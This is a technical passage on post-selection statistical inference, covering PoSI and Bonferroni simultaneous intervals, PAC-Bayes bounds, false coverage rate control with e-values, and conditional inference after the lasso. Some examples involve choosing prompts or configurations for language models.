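Here $X_{j\cdot M}$ is what remains of predictor $j$ after regressing it on the other predictors in $M$. The constant $K_{\text{PoSI}}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the largest standardized error over all coefficients in all submodels. It depends on the predictors but not on the outcomes, so the analyst can compute it in advance. The method assumes normal errors with equal variance. It also needs one estimate $\hat\sigma$ of their standard deviation that doesn't come from the chosen submodel, because otherwise the selection could affect that estimate too.

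The review by Kuchibhotla and colleagues applies PoSI to data on Boston house prices. Thirteen predictors generate 53,248 coefficients, for which Bonferroni would require a half-width of 4.90 standard errors. Scheffé's method, which covers every linear combination of the coefficients, requires 4.73. PoSI accounts for the correlations between the coefficients' errors and requires only 3.59, which is 1.8 times the uncorrected half-width. A bootstrap version of PoSI that does not assume the linear model is correct requires 4.62.

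For large $p$, the PoSI constant can range from about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ to a multiple of $\sqrt p$. It is smallest when the predictors are uncorrelated, because each predictor then has the same coefficient in every submodel and only $p$ targets remain. If every pair of predictors is equally correlated, the constant is at most about twice this minimum.

The constant can grow at the much larger $\sqrt p$ rate even when the analyst cares about only one predictor. Berk and colleagues construct an example in which the other $p-1$ predictors are uncorrelated controls that together explain almost all of the variation in that predictor. Searching over sets of controls then requires a constant of up to about $0.6363\sqrt p$. Berk and colleagues also prove that no set of predictors requires more than about $0.866\sqrt p$, compared with $\sqrt p$ for Scheffé's method.

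The factor 0.866 is $\sqrt3/2$, and a geometric argument shows where it comes from. Random noise in $p$ dimensions has length close to $\sqrt p$. Each coefficient corresponds to a direction, and its standardized error is the length of the noise along that direction. This exceeds $K$ only if the noise points into a small cap around the direction or its opposite, and such a cap takes up roughly $(1-K^2/p)^{p/2}$ of the sphere. There are roughly $2^p$ directions. Even without overlaps, their caps cover a negligible part of the sphere unless

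$$2^p\,(1-K^2/p)^{p/2} \gtrsim 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K \lesssim \sqrt{\tfrac34\,p}.$$

With 1,000 predictors, the approximate minimum is 3.7, and the worst case lies between 20 and 27. An analyst can reduce the worst case by deciding in advance to consider only small models. For example, models with at most three predictors contain about 500 million coefficients in total, and Bonferroni covers them all with a half-width of 6.5. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) shows that, in general, the constant can be far below $0.866\sqrt p$ when the submodels use a vanishing share of the predictors.

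Computing the exact constant becomes difficult beyond about twenty predictors, which already generate more than ten million coefficients. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing the submodels. Least-squares estimates depend on the data only through the average products of the predictors with one another and with the outcome, so a bound on the largest error in those averages controls the estimation error in every submodel at once. This doesn't require any linear model to be correct or the errors to be normal. However, the resulting confidence regions constrain several coefficients jointly and don't directly give an interval for each one.

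### Why a guarantee for every rule must be simultaneous

Protecting every candidate may seem excessive when the selector will report only one. But Kuchibhotla and colleagues, building on the earlier PoSI paper, prove that nothing weaker is enough if the selection rule can be anything. For a fixed set of candidates and their intervals $C_k$, the following are equivalent:

1. $P(\mu_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every rule that selects a candidate $\hat k$ from the set.
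2. $P(\mu_k \in C_k \text{ for every } k) \ge 1-\alpha$.

The second statement implies the first because the selected interval is one of the $C_k$. To prove the converse, consider a selector that always picks the worst-covered candidate. If any interval misses its target, this selector reports one that does. Otherwise it reports any candidate. The reported interval then contains its target exactly when all the intervals do:

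$$\{\mu_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}\} = \bigcap_k \{\mu_k \in C_k\}.$$

By the first statement, the event on the left has probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the event on the right does too. The proof uses nothing specific to regression or the normal distribution.

A guarantee for every selection rule has to cover this selector, even though it depends on the true values, because for any fixed true values its rule is a function from datasets to candidates.

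A selection rule can also do this much damage without using the true coefficients. Berk and colleagues describe "significance hunting", which means choosing the model that contains the most significant coefficient. The other predictors in that model are included only because they make this coefficient look stronger. Suppose no predictor has any relation to the outcome. All the true coefficients are then zero, so the most significant coefficient also has the largest standardized error, and its interval misses whenever any interval does.

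The same thing happens in the simpler problem of comparing candidates directly. If ten independent candidates all have a true value of zero and the selector reports the one whose estimate is furthest from zero, its plain 95% interval covers the truth 60% of the time. Its Bonferroni interval covers the truth 95.1% of the time, so it is only slightly wider than necessary.

Simultaneous intervals are therefore useful when the selection method is unknown or undisclosed. A reader has to trust that the list of possible models was fixed in advance, but doesn't have to trust the analyst's account of how many they tried. If an analyst starts with ten predictors and decides after seeing the data to try products of them as well, the original constant no longer applies.

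### Sets too large to list

Bonferroni doesn't have to treat the candidates equally. Before seeing the data, the analyst can give candidate $k$ a share $w_k$ of the error rate, as long as the shares add up to at most one. The Hoeffding half-width becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w_k)+\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

Suppose a company wants intervals that hold for all $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word prompts. If each prompt gets an equal share of the allowed error probability, the half-width with 1,000 questions is 31 percentage points. Before scoring any prompts, the company could instead set each prompt's share in proportion to the probability that a language model would write it. A fairly natural prompt with probability $10^{-20}$ then gets a half-width of 16 points. Gibberish prompts get wider intervals, but a tuner is less likely to select them.

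This doesn't help with a neural network's weights, which can vary continuously. A continuous distribution gives every exact setting of the weights a share of zero, and the half-width is then infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds, which the computer scientist David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, get round this by evaluating a distribution over weights rather than one exact setting. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

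The analyst fixes a distribution $Q_0$ over the weights before seeing the data. Training may then choose any other distribution $Q$. Let $\hat a(Q)$ be the average accuracy on the $n$ scored questions of networks drawn from $Q$, and $a(Q)$ their average accuracy on new questions from the same source. In a standard form of the bound, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$a(Q) \ge \hat a(Q) - \sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\alpha)}{2n}} \quad\text{for every } Q \text{ at once}.$$

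The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ is the average of $\ln(Q/Q_0)$ over draws from $Q$. It measures, in nats, how far training has moved $Q$ from the starting distribution $Q_0$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on candidate $k$ from a list, the divergence is $\ln(1/w_k)$, as in the unequal Bonferroni correction. The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so training can use any method, and the same questions, to choose $Q$.

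For example, let $Q_0$ and $Q$ be normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ for each weight, centred on the weights before and after training. The divergence is the squared distance between the centres, divided by $2s^2$. If training moves each of a million weights by $0.01s$, the divergence is 50 nats. With 1,000 questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, true accuracy could be up to 17 points below the measured accuracy. If each weight moves by $0.1s$, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the bound allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing that gap to 10 points would take about 250,000 questions.

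A larger $s$ reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the weights, which can make the networks less accurate. The guarantee covers the average performance of networks drawn from $Q$, not the performance of the single network at its centre, which a company would normally deploy.

Reinforcement learning for language models often penalizes a different Kullback–Leibler divergence, the one between two policies' distributions over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. That divergence can't replace $D(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ in the bound.

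To see why, suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions at random. Training makes it memorize the answers to the 1,000 scored questions and changes nothing else. It now scores 100% on those questions but is still right only half the time on new ones. Its per-prompt divergence from the original policy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on the scored questions and zero on others. With 0.69 as the divergence, the formula would give a maximum gap of 6 points, but the real gap is 50.

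The correct calculation treats a policy as its full table of answers, with every table equally likely under $Q_0$. Memorizing 1,000 answers then gives a divergence of $1{,}000\ln2$, or 693 nats. At that divergence the bound allows a gap of 59 points, which is enough to cover the gap that memorization produces. The per-prompt average doesn't count how many separate facts training has taken from the data.

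### Paying only for plausible winners

Simultaneous intervals get wider with every candidate on the list, including those that had no chance of winning. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have won. Because the data determine which candidates count as plausible, the method uses a small part of the error rate, $\nu$, to make sure that the list of plausible winners is long enough.

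Let $q$ be the half-width that covers all the original candidates at error rate $\nu$. With probability at least $1-\nu$, every estimate is within $q$ of its true value. In that case:

- A candidate can win only if its true value is within $2q$ of the best true value. The candidates that meet this condition form a fixed set, although nobody knows which they are.
- Each of them has an estimate within $4q$ of the highest estimate, because its own estimate is at most $q$ too low and the highest estimate is at most $q$ above the best true value.

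The analyst keeps every candidate whose estimate is within $4q$ of the highest and computes simultaneous intervals for them at error rate $\alpha-\nu$. The kept candidates include the whole fixed set, so the intervals are at least as wide as that set requires. The total error rate is at most $\nu + (\alpha-\nu) = \alpha$.

With a thousand candidates, equal standard errors, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.005$, Bonferroni gives $q = 4.56$, so the analyst keeps every candidate within 18.3 standard errors of the winner. If only three remain, the winner's half-width falls from 4.06 standard errors to 2.43. But for prompts with accuracies around 70% on 1,000 questions, 18.3 standard errors is about 26 points, so the method would rarely eliminate any of a thousand rewrites of one prompt. A refined version still never gives a wider interval than the ordinary simultaneous one. Zrnic and Fithian's later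 zoom correction adapts more closely to the single winner.

The method can also cover several reported candidates at once. If the selection rule picks every candidate above a threshold fixed in advance, the margin below the threshold is only $2q$. In an example with a time series of 1,000 points, Zrnic and Fithian constructed a confidence band only where the series exceeded a threshold, and it was about 1.5 times narrower than a band covering the whole series.

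They also compared the method with conditional inference. In simulations with up to 1,000 candidates, adding candidates that were far behind widened ordinary simultaneous intervals but barely affected the local ones. Conditional intervals varied a lot and became long when many candidates were nearly tied. When the noise wasn't normal, conditional methods based on a normal approximation could fall well below their stated 90% coverage, while both simultaneous methods stayed above 90%.

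Results were also mixed for twenty years of temperature records. The conditional interval was much wider than the others for the warmest day of the year, but it was the shortest for the warmest location, where one place was clearly warmer than the rest.

The same idea applies to machine learning, where the candidates may be an infinite class of prediction rules and the selected rule is the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Zrnic and Fithian show that a bound on the selected rule's true loss needs to allow only for the complexity of rules that fit nearly as well. The margin that counts as "nearly" is again generous. For losses between 0 and 1, with 1,000 observations and $\nu = 0.005$, it is at least 0.41, so poor rules may still count. With 100,000 observations, that minimum falls to 0.04.

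Unlike ordinary simultaneous intervals, local intervals require the analyst to know the selection rule in advance, because a different rule could have different plausible winners. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge that the ordinary method is more robust to data manipulation that readers can't see. An AI agent that doesn't select by a rule known in advance would need the ordinary method.

### When the wrong candidate wins

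The main objection to simultaneous intervals is that their coverage can fall below the nominal level when a particular candidate is selected. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, 90% Bonferroni intervals had 98.3% coverage overall, but only 81.1% when a worthless candidate was selected over the one good one.

In their results, the plain interval covered the winner's true value in 85.2% of all datasets, in 93.6% of those that the good candidate won, and in none of the others. A worthless candidate must therefore have won about 9% of the time. The Bonferroni interval missed in only 1.7% of all datasets, but essentially all those misses were in the 9% that a worthless candidate won, so it missed in about 19% of those.

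The problem is limited to candidates that rarely win. A Bonferroni interval for candidate $k$ misses in at most a share $\alpha/K$ of all datasets, so

$$P(\text{miss} \mid k \text{ wins}) \le \frac{\alpha/K}{P(k \text{ wins})}.$$

Any candidate that wins in at least one of every $K$ datasets on average therefore keeps its full conditional coverage. All candidates meet this condition when they are equally good and their estimates are independent and equally noisy. The guarantee can fail for a candidate that rarely wins, and the user can't tell from the data alone whether the winner is one of these.

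Those who want only unconditional coverage reply that a confidence level describes how a procedure performs over many datasets, which is how Berk and colleagues define their guarantee. The 98.3% coverage is enough for an organization that publishes hundreds of winners and cares how many of its published intervals are wrong.

There is also a practical argument for unconditional coverage. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that conditional methods are tailored to one formal selection rule, while real analysts try several and change their minds. Conditioning on the wrong rule guarantees neither conditional nor unconditional coverage. Kivaranovic and Leeb showed that even with the right rule, conditional intervals have infinite expected length in some common problems.

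A separate objection is that Bonferroni intervals are centred on an estimate that is too high on average. For the best of sixteen equally good candidates with independent errors, the 95% interval runs on average from 1.2 standard errors below the true value to 4.7 above it, and much of the upper part is unnecessary.

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, tested how much this matters when a selector adds random noise to the estimates before choosing the highest. They compared symmetric intervals around the winner's estimate with intervals from data fission. With a hundred equally good candidates, the fission intervals were shorter on average than even the shortest symmetric interval with the same coverage, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true values. But fission works only if the selector uses the noisy estimates alone, whereas a simultaneous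 interval remains valid even if the selector has seen all the data.

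## False coverage rate control: limiting the share of wrong intervals among those reported

A laboratory that screens 1,000 molecules and follows up twenty may tolerate one wrong interval among the twenty. If so, simultaneous intervals for all 1,000 are wider than it needs. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed controlling the false coverage rate (FCR) instead and gave a simple procedure.

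### The procedure

The selector picks $R$ of the $K$ candidates, and the analyst gives each selected candidate an interval with confidence level $1 - R\alpha/K$. The table below shows these intervals for normally distributed estimates, with 1,000 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$. The last column includes a penalty that some selection rules require.

| Candidates reported | Confidence level of each interval | Half-width, in standard errors | Half-width with the penalty |
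|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 3.82 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 3.40 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.96 | 2.71 |

When only one of the 1,000 candidates is reported, the procedure is the Bonferroni correction. When all 1,000 are reported, it leaves the ordinary 95% intervals unchanged, because no selection has taken place and on average 5% of ordinary intervals miss the true value. In between, the width depends on the share of candidates reported, so reporting 20 out of 1,000 widens the intervals as much as reporting 200 out of 10,000.

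Suppose all 1,000 candidates are equally good, their errors are independent, and the selector reports the twenty highest estimates. About 98% of the plain 95% intervals on that list would miss. With 99.9% intervals, the list contains half a miss on average, which is an FCR of 2.5%. (The other half of the error allowance goes to estimates that are far too low, and those never make the list.)

### Why it works, and when it needs adjusting

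Assume that the estimates are independent. Assume also that, once the other estimates are fixed, the list has the same length $R_k$ whenever candidate $k$ is on it. This is true of "report the top twenty" and of "report everything above 70%". Then

$$\text{FCR} = \sum_k E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{k \text{ reported},\ C_k \text{ misses}\}}{R}\right] \le \sum_k E\left[\frac{P(C_k \text{ misses} \mid \text{other estimates})}{R_k}\right] \le \sum_k \frac{1}{R_k}\cdot\frac{R_k\,\alpha}{K} = \alpha ,$$

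where the last sum holds for any values of the other estimates. The first inequality drops the requirement that $k$ be reported. Even if an interval is wrong every time the selector reports it, the probability that it is both reported and wrong can't exceed the probability that it is wrong.

Some rules break the second assumption. One is "report every candidate within two standard errors of the leader". If candidate $k$ has a very high estimate, it becomes the leader and the others drop off the list, so the length of the list depends on $k$'s own error. For such rules, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace $R$ with the smallest length the list could have if $k$'s estimate changed while the other estimates stayed the same and $k$ remained on the list. In this example that minimum is one for every candidate, so all reported candidates get Bonferroni intervals, however long the list is.

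Finding that minimum requires knowing the rule. If the analyst doesn't know the rule, or if the estimates may depend on each other in any way, the procedure divides $\alpha$ by $\ell_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, which is about 7.5 for $K = 1{,}000$ candidates.

The penalty comes from the worst thing a selector could do. Let $p$ be the smallest error level at which candidate $k$'s interval would exclude its true value, which for an exact interval is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the analyst runs the procedure at level $a$, a list of length $s$ produces a miss when $p \le sa/K$, and the miss adds $1/s$ to the share of wrong intervals. The most damaging selector therefore reports the shortest list on which the interval still misses. On average, candidate $k$ then contributes

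$$\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{a}{K}\cdot\frac1s = \frac{a\,\ell_K}{K},$$

and all $K$ candidates together contribute at most $a\,\ell_K$. Setting $a = \alpha/\ell_K$ brings this back to $\alpha$. A rule that always reports exactly one candidate doesn't need the penalty, because it can't vary the length of its list.

### Quoting the top interval, and padding the list

The misses tend to be at the top of the list. With $K$ equally good candidates and independent errors, the interval of the highest-ranked candidate misses with probability of about

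$$1 - \left(1-\frac{R\alpha}{2K}\right)^{K} \approx 1 - e^{-R\alpha/2}.$$

If 1,000 independent candidates all have the same true value and the false coverage rate is controlled at 5%, the interval for the best-looking candidate misses 2.5% of the time when the selector reports only that one, 39% when it reports the top twenty and 92% when it reports the top hundred. If it reports all 1,000 and a press release quotes only the best, the quoted interval is an ordinary 95% interval with no adjustment for selection, and it almost always misses.

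A selector can exploit false coverage rate control by reporting extra estimates to narrow the interval for the best one. Suppose a company has tested 1,000 prompts on 1,000 questions, and the best one scored 70%. If the company reports only that prompt, the interval is ± 5.9 percentage points. If it adds 99 runners-up in an appendix, the interval for the best prompt shrinks to ± 4.1 points, and if it lists every prompt, the interval shrinks to ± 2.8 points, even though the company has learned nothing more about the best prompt.

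The problem comes from the definition of the FCR, and it can be worse with other procedures. A report could contain twenty intervals, nineteen of which run from 0 to 100% accuracy and are therefore always right. The twentieth could then be wrong every time, and the FCR would still be 5%. The false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejected hypotheses, has the same weakness. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a 2001 warning by Helmut Finner and Markus Roters about "cheating with FDR", in which a researcher adds one hypothesis that is sure to be rejected and can then test the hypothesis of interest at level $2\alpha$.

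An analyst can pad a selection without intending to. Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, argue that the same analyst usually controls both the selection and the inference, so the choice of what to select is part of the method and can be optimized. In their toy example, an analyst selects the p-values below a cutoff $\lambda$, divides them by $\lambda$ to correct for the selection, and rejects a hypothesis if the result is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a p-value must be at most 0.005 to reject when $\lambda = 0.1$, but 0.05 is enough when $\lambda = 1$, which selects everything. Rewarding an automated selector for narrow intervals would therefore also reward it for selecting more.

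A list of fixed length $R$ contains at most $R\alpha$ wrong intervals on average, so the probability that any particular interval picked from it is wrong is at most $R\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is 10% for two reported candidates but 100% for twenty, which guarantees nothing.

The better remedy is to settle the list of candidates that people will act on, count only those in $R$, and then compute the intervals. Deleting entries afterwards can invalidate the coverage guarantee. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) makes the same point about FDR, whose guarantee covers only the full set that a method returns, and identifies which smaller sets a researcher may report instead.

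### Intervals built from e-values

If people revise the list several times, nobody can write down the selection rule, so the ordinary procedure needs its penalty. Xu and colleagues avoid this penalty by using a special kind of interval.

An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, and a payout of $1/\alpha$ dollars or more has probability at most $\alpha$. To build an interval for candidate $k$, the analyst computes an e-value $E_k(\theta)$ for every possible true value $\theta$ and keeps the values with $E_k(\theta) < 1/\alpha$.

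For a normal estimate $Y_k$ with standard error $\sigma$, one choice is

$$E_k(\theta) = \tfrac12\left(e^{\lambda z - \lambda^2/2} + e^{-\lambda z - \lambda^2/2}\right), \qquad z = \frac{Y_k-\theta}{\sigma}.$$

Half the dollar is a bet that the true value is above $\theta$, and the other half is a bet that it is below. The analyst fixes $\lambda$, which controls how aggressive the bet is, before seeing the data.

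The levels are the same as before, $1 - R\alpha/K$. A reported interval now misses when $E_k(\mu_k) \ge K/(R\alpha)$. Since the indicator of the event $x \ge c$ is never larger than $x/c$,

$$\text{FCR} \le E\left[\frac1R \sum_{k \text{ reported}} \frac{R\,\alpha}{K}\,E_k(\mu_k)\right] \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[E_k(\mu_k)\big] \le \alpha .$$

The $R$ cancels within each dataset, before any averaging, so it doesn't matter how the selector chose it. Dependence between the candidates doesn't matter either, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Even the selector that did the most damage earlier can't break the bound. A miss on a short list counts for more, but it also requires a proportionally larger e-value, and the expected e-value can't exceed 1.

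So a person or an AI agent can look at the intervals and revise the list as many times as they like, as long as the $K$ candidates were fixed in advance. But padding the list still works, because the guarantee holds for every selection rule, including reporting everything.

An e-value interval can be wider than an ordinary one at the same confidence level. For twenty normal estimates out of 1,000, the e-value interval has a half-width of 3.90 standard errors when $\lambda$ is set to the best value for a list of that length, compared with 3.82 for the ordinary interval with the penalty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that e-value intervals are not the tightest for normal data. They also show how to convert any interval into an e-value interval that reproduces the penalized one exactly, so the analyst never has to accept a wider interval.

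The gain comes where analysts would use e-value intervals anyway. Hoeffding intervals are one example, provided that the analyst tunes them beforehand to the expected length of the list. If 20 of 1,000 prompts are selected and each is tested on 1,000 questions, the half-width is 6.2 points, compared with 6.9 with the penalty. An analyst who trusts the normal approximation can get a narrower interval even with the penalty, ± 5.5 points at 70% accuracy. Analysts would also use e-value intervals for an experiment that people monitor daily and stop when the results look clear.

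Xu and colleagues tried the method on 263 such product experiments at Twitter, using a simplified version of one team's criteria for launching a feature and an FCR of 10%. The e-value intervals justified a launch in 127 experiments and the penalized ordinary intervals in 122. In those 122, the e-value intervals took 1.2 days on average to justify a launch, compared with 1.5 for the penalized intervals. The improvement was modest, but it required no assumption about how the metrics depended on one another.

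A selector with random behaviour, such as an AI agent, may report a different list each time it runs on the same data. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) pools the runs, weights the candidates, and assigns each candidate the smallest interval that contains all the intervals it received. This controls a weighted version of the FCR.

### A test on configurations of a language model

In *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) use e-values to evaluate shortlisted models. They estimate the whole distribution of each model's scores, because a user may care about how often a response takes longer than two or five seconds as well as the average time. For each shortlisted model, they draw a band around the observed cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the share of cases at or below each score. A band counts as wrong if the true curve leaves it at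 any point. They can use all the data both to choose the shortlist and to draw the bands.

In the main language-model test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated questions from the Spider benchmark into database queries. The 43 candidates were ways of generating the query: a single attempt, the best of several attempts, or repeated revision of a draft, each with different randomness settings. The FCR check used 500 random splits, each with 100 examples for choosing the shortlist and drawing the bands, and 100 others as a stand-in for the truth. With an allowed FCR of 10%, the bands missed 3.1% of the time for a shortlist of five, 4.6% for ten and 7.0% for twenty. On a second benchmark, BIRD, with five of ten configurations shortlisted, the corrected bands missed 8.7% of the time and uncorrected bands 37.2%.

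The last comparison may overstate selection bias because its stand-in for the truth is itself noisy. Even without selection, two random samples of 100 scores from the same continuous distribution differ by more than the uncorrected band allows about 37% of the time, and by more than the corrected band allows about 8% of the time. If the BIRD test divided its 200 examples in half, as the Spider test did, this noise alone would explain nearly all of both figures in that comparison.

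A simulation in which Farzaneh and Simeone knew the true distributions supports this reading. They shortlisted the better half of 2,000 regression models. The uncorrected bands missed between 8% and 11% of the time, close to the allowed 10%, while the corrected bands missed at most 0.5% of the time and were almost 50% wider. Keeping half of a large set of similar models is a mild form of selection, so there was little bias to correct.

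In another simulation, with 31 models and 200 observations, the half-width of the corrected e-value bands fell from 0.149 with two models on the shortlist to 0.119 with thirty. Bonferroni bands based on the same inequality would have a half-width of 0.127 and would hold simultaneously for all 31 models. They would be narrower than the e-value bands for shortlists of up to ten models.

Farzaneh and Simeone then pick one model from the shortlist, the one whose band guarantees the best score at a chosen level of reliability. The FCR guarantee doesn't cover that final choice. With five models on the list and an FCR of 10%, the chosen model's band could be wrong up to half the time, whereas a Bonferroni band would be wrong at most 10% of the time.

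## Conditional selective inference after the lasso

Conditional selective inference gives every reported interval the conditional coverage that false coverage rate control does not guarantee, and the selector can still use all the data. The analyst must know exactly which datasets would have led to the same choice. For the lasso, a regression method, a formula describes these datasets.

### What the lasso selects

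The statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996. It fits a regression and chooses its predictors in a single step, by finding the coefficients $b$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\|y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j| .$$

The first term measures how badly the regression fits the outcomes $y$. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A predictor gets a nonzero coefficient only if this improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, so many coefficients are exactly zero. The predictors with nonzero coefficients form the selected model $M$, and a larger $\lambda$ generally makes $M$ smaller.

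The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients towards zero, so analysts often refit the selected predictors by ordinary least squares and report those coefficients. The target for predictor $j$ is then $\beta_{j\cdot M}$, the same model-dependent coefficient as in PoSI. The lasso tends to select predictors whose estimated effects happen to be large in this dataset, so a confidence interval that ignores the selection misses the target too often.

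### From the selection to an interval

*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) derives the distribution of the refitted coefficient conditional on the selection. It assumes that $y$ is normal with an unknown mean vector $\mu$ and independent errors of known standard deviation $\sigma$.

The derivation starts from two conditions that hold at the lasso solution $\hat\beta$. Every selected predictor satisfies $x_j^\top(y-X\hat\beta)=\lambda s_j$, where $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of its coefficient. For every other predictor, the same product lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If the model $M$ and its signs $s$ are given, the first condition can be solved for the coefficients:

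$$\hat\beta_M=(X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}(X_M^\top y-\lambda s).$$

The lasso selects $M$ with signs $s$ when these coefficients have the signs $s$ and the products for all other predictors stay within $\pm\lambda$. With $M$ and $s$ fixed, both requirements are linear inequalities in $y$, which Lee and colleagues write as $Ay\le b$. If the lasso selects three of ten predictors, there are three inequalities for the signs and fourteen for the other seven predictors. The datasets that satisfy all seventeen form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, so statisticians call this the polyhedral method.

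The refitted coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, $T=\eta^\top y$, with standard error $\sigma_T=\sigma\|\eta\|$. The dataset splits into two parts,

$$y = cT+z,\qquad c=\eta/\|\eta\|^2 ,$$

where $z$ is everything in $y$ that doesn't affect $T$. The two parts are uncorrelated and normal, and therefore independent. Substituting this into row $i$ of the inequalities gives

$$(Ac)_i\,T\le b_i-(Az)_i .$$

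Each row therefore sets an upper or lower limit on $T$, or does not constrain it. The tightest lower limit is $V^-(z)$ and the tightest upper limit is $V^+(z)$. As $T$ increases with $z$ held fixed, the dataset moves along a straight line that enters the polyhedron at $T = V^-(z)$ and leaves it at $T = V^+(z)$.

Since $T$ is independent of $z$, the selection does only one thing to its distribution: it cuts off everything outside the limits. What remains is a truncated normal distribution, with distribution function

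$$F_\beta(T)=\frac{\Phi\big(\tfrac{T-\beta}{\sigma_T}\big)-\Phi\big(\tfrac{V^--\beta}{\sigma_T}\big)}{\Phi\big(\tfrac{V^+-\beta}{\sigma_T}\big)-\Phi\big(\tfrac{V^--\beta}{\sigma_T}\big)} .$$

At the true value of $\beta$, $F_\beta(T)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 95% interval consists of every $\beta$ for which $F_\beta(T)$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Because $F_\beta(T)$ falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, a simple search can find the two ends of the interval. Coverage is exactly 95% for each combination of model, signs and $z$, so averaging over the signs and $z$ gives 95% for each model.

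Conditioning on the signs as well as the model simplifies the computation. Conditioning on the model alone requires taking the union of the polyhedra for all $2^{|M|}$ possible sign patterns, so the permitted range for $T$ may consist of several separate intervals. Five selected predictors give a manageable 32 patterns, but thirty give more than a billion. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) uses the same truncation argument for methods that build a regression in steps.

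### An estimate near the threshold and one far above it

The formulas are simple when the predictors are uncorrelated and each has length one. A predictor's least-squares coefficient is then the same in every model, and the lasso selects the predictor when that coefficient is larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. If the standard error is 1 and $\lambda = 2$, the estimate for a predictor selected with a positive sign follows a normal distribution truncated to values above 2.

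| Estimate | Plain 95% interval | Given the selection and the sign | Given the selection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.14 to 4.06 | −34.81 to 3.15 | −0.70 to 3.15 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 to 4.46 | −4.99 to 4.31 | −0.44 to 4.31 |
| 3.0 | 1.04 to 4.96 | −0.93 to 4.93 | −0.05 to 4.93 |
| 5.0 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 2.96 to 6.96 | 2.96 to 6.96 |

When the estimate is 5, the correction hardly changes the interval, because a predictor with a true coefficient near 5 would almost always have been selected. When the estimate is 3, the plain interval lies well above zero, but both conditional intervals include zero.

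When the estimate is 2.1, the interval that conditions on the sign extends down to −34.81. If that were the true coefficient, the estimate would almost never exceed 2. But the interval takes into account only the datasets where it does, and about one in forty of those would give an estimate of 2.1 or more. Dropping the condition on the sign solves the problem in this case. A predictor with a true coefficient of −34.81 would almost always be selected with a negative estimate, so an estimate of 2.1 rules that value out. The resulting interval is slightly shorter than the plain one.

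Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 25 observations and 50 predictors. Conditioning on the signs widened the intervals almost not at all when the real effects were strong, but made them very wide when the effects were weak. In a diabetes dataset, the lasso selected four predictors. The conditional intervals for the strong effects were nearly identical to the plain ones, while PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide and intervals from splitting the data in half were 1.41 times as wide. One predictor, a blood measurement, was significant by the plain interval but not by any of the three corrected ones.

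### Normal noise, known variance and a fixed penalty

The method is exact only if the errors are normal with a known variance and the analyst fixed the penalty in advance.

The variance is usually the easiest of these to handle. If there are more observations than predictors, the analyst can estimate it from the regression on all the predictors. Otherwise, Lee and colleagues suggest using a value that is too high, which under certain conditions only makes the intervals wider than necessary.

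The normality assumption is more of a problem, because the method relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail. *Selective inference with a randomized response* (Tian and Taylor, 2015) gives an example in which each observation is −1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and a researcher reports the mean only if it is more than two standard errors above zero. The true mean is −0.5, so with many observations the mean is hardly ever reported. When it is, the truncated normal formula is wrong, and collecting more data doesn't fix it.

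*Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (Shen, Gregory and Huang, 2026) handles outcomes that are counts or yes-or-no answers by converting the problem into an approximately normal one. Software fits models for such outcomes by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. The method treats the adjusted outcomes from the last of these problems as normal data and runs both the lasso and the conditional inference on them. The justification is for large samples.

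Analysts most readily break the assumption of a fixed penalty, because they usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the lasso with several penalties on part of the data, check which fit best predicts the rest, and repeat this with other parts held out. The penalty then depends on the data, as the selected predictors do. A formula that treats the penalty as fixed conditions on a set of datasets including some that would have led to a different penalty.

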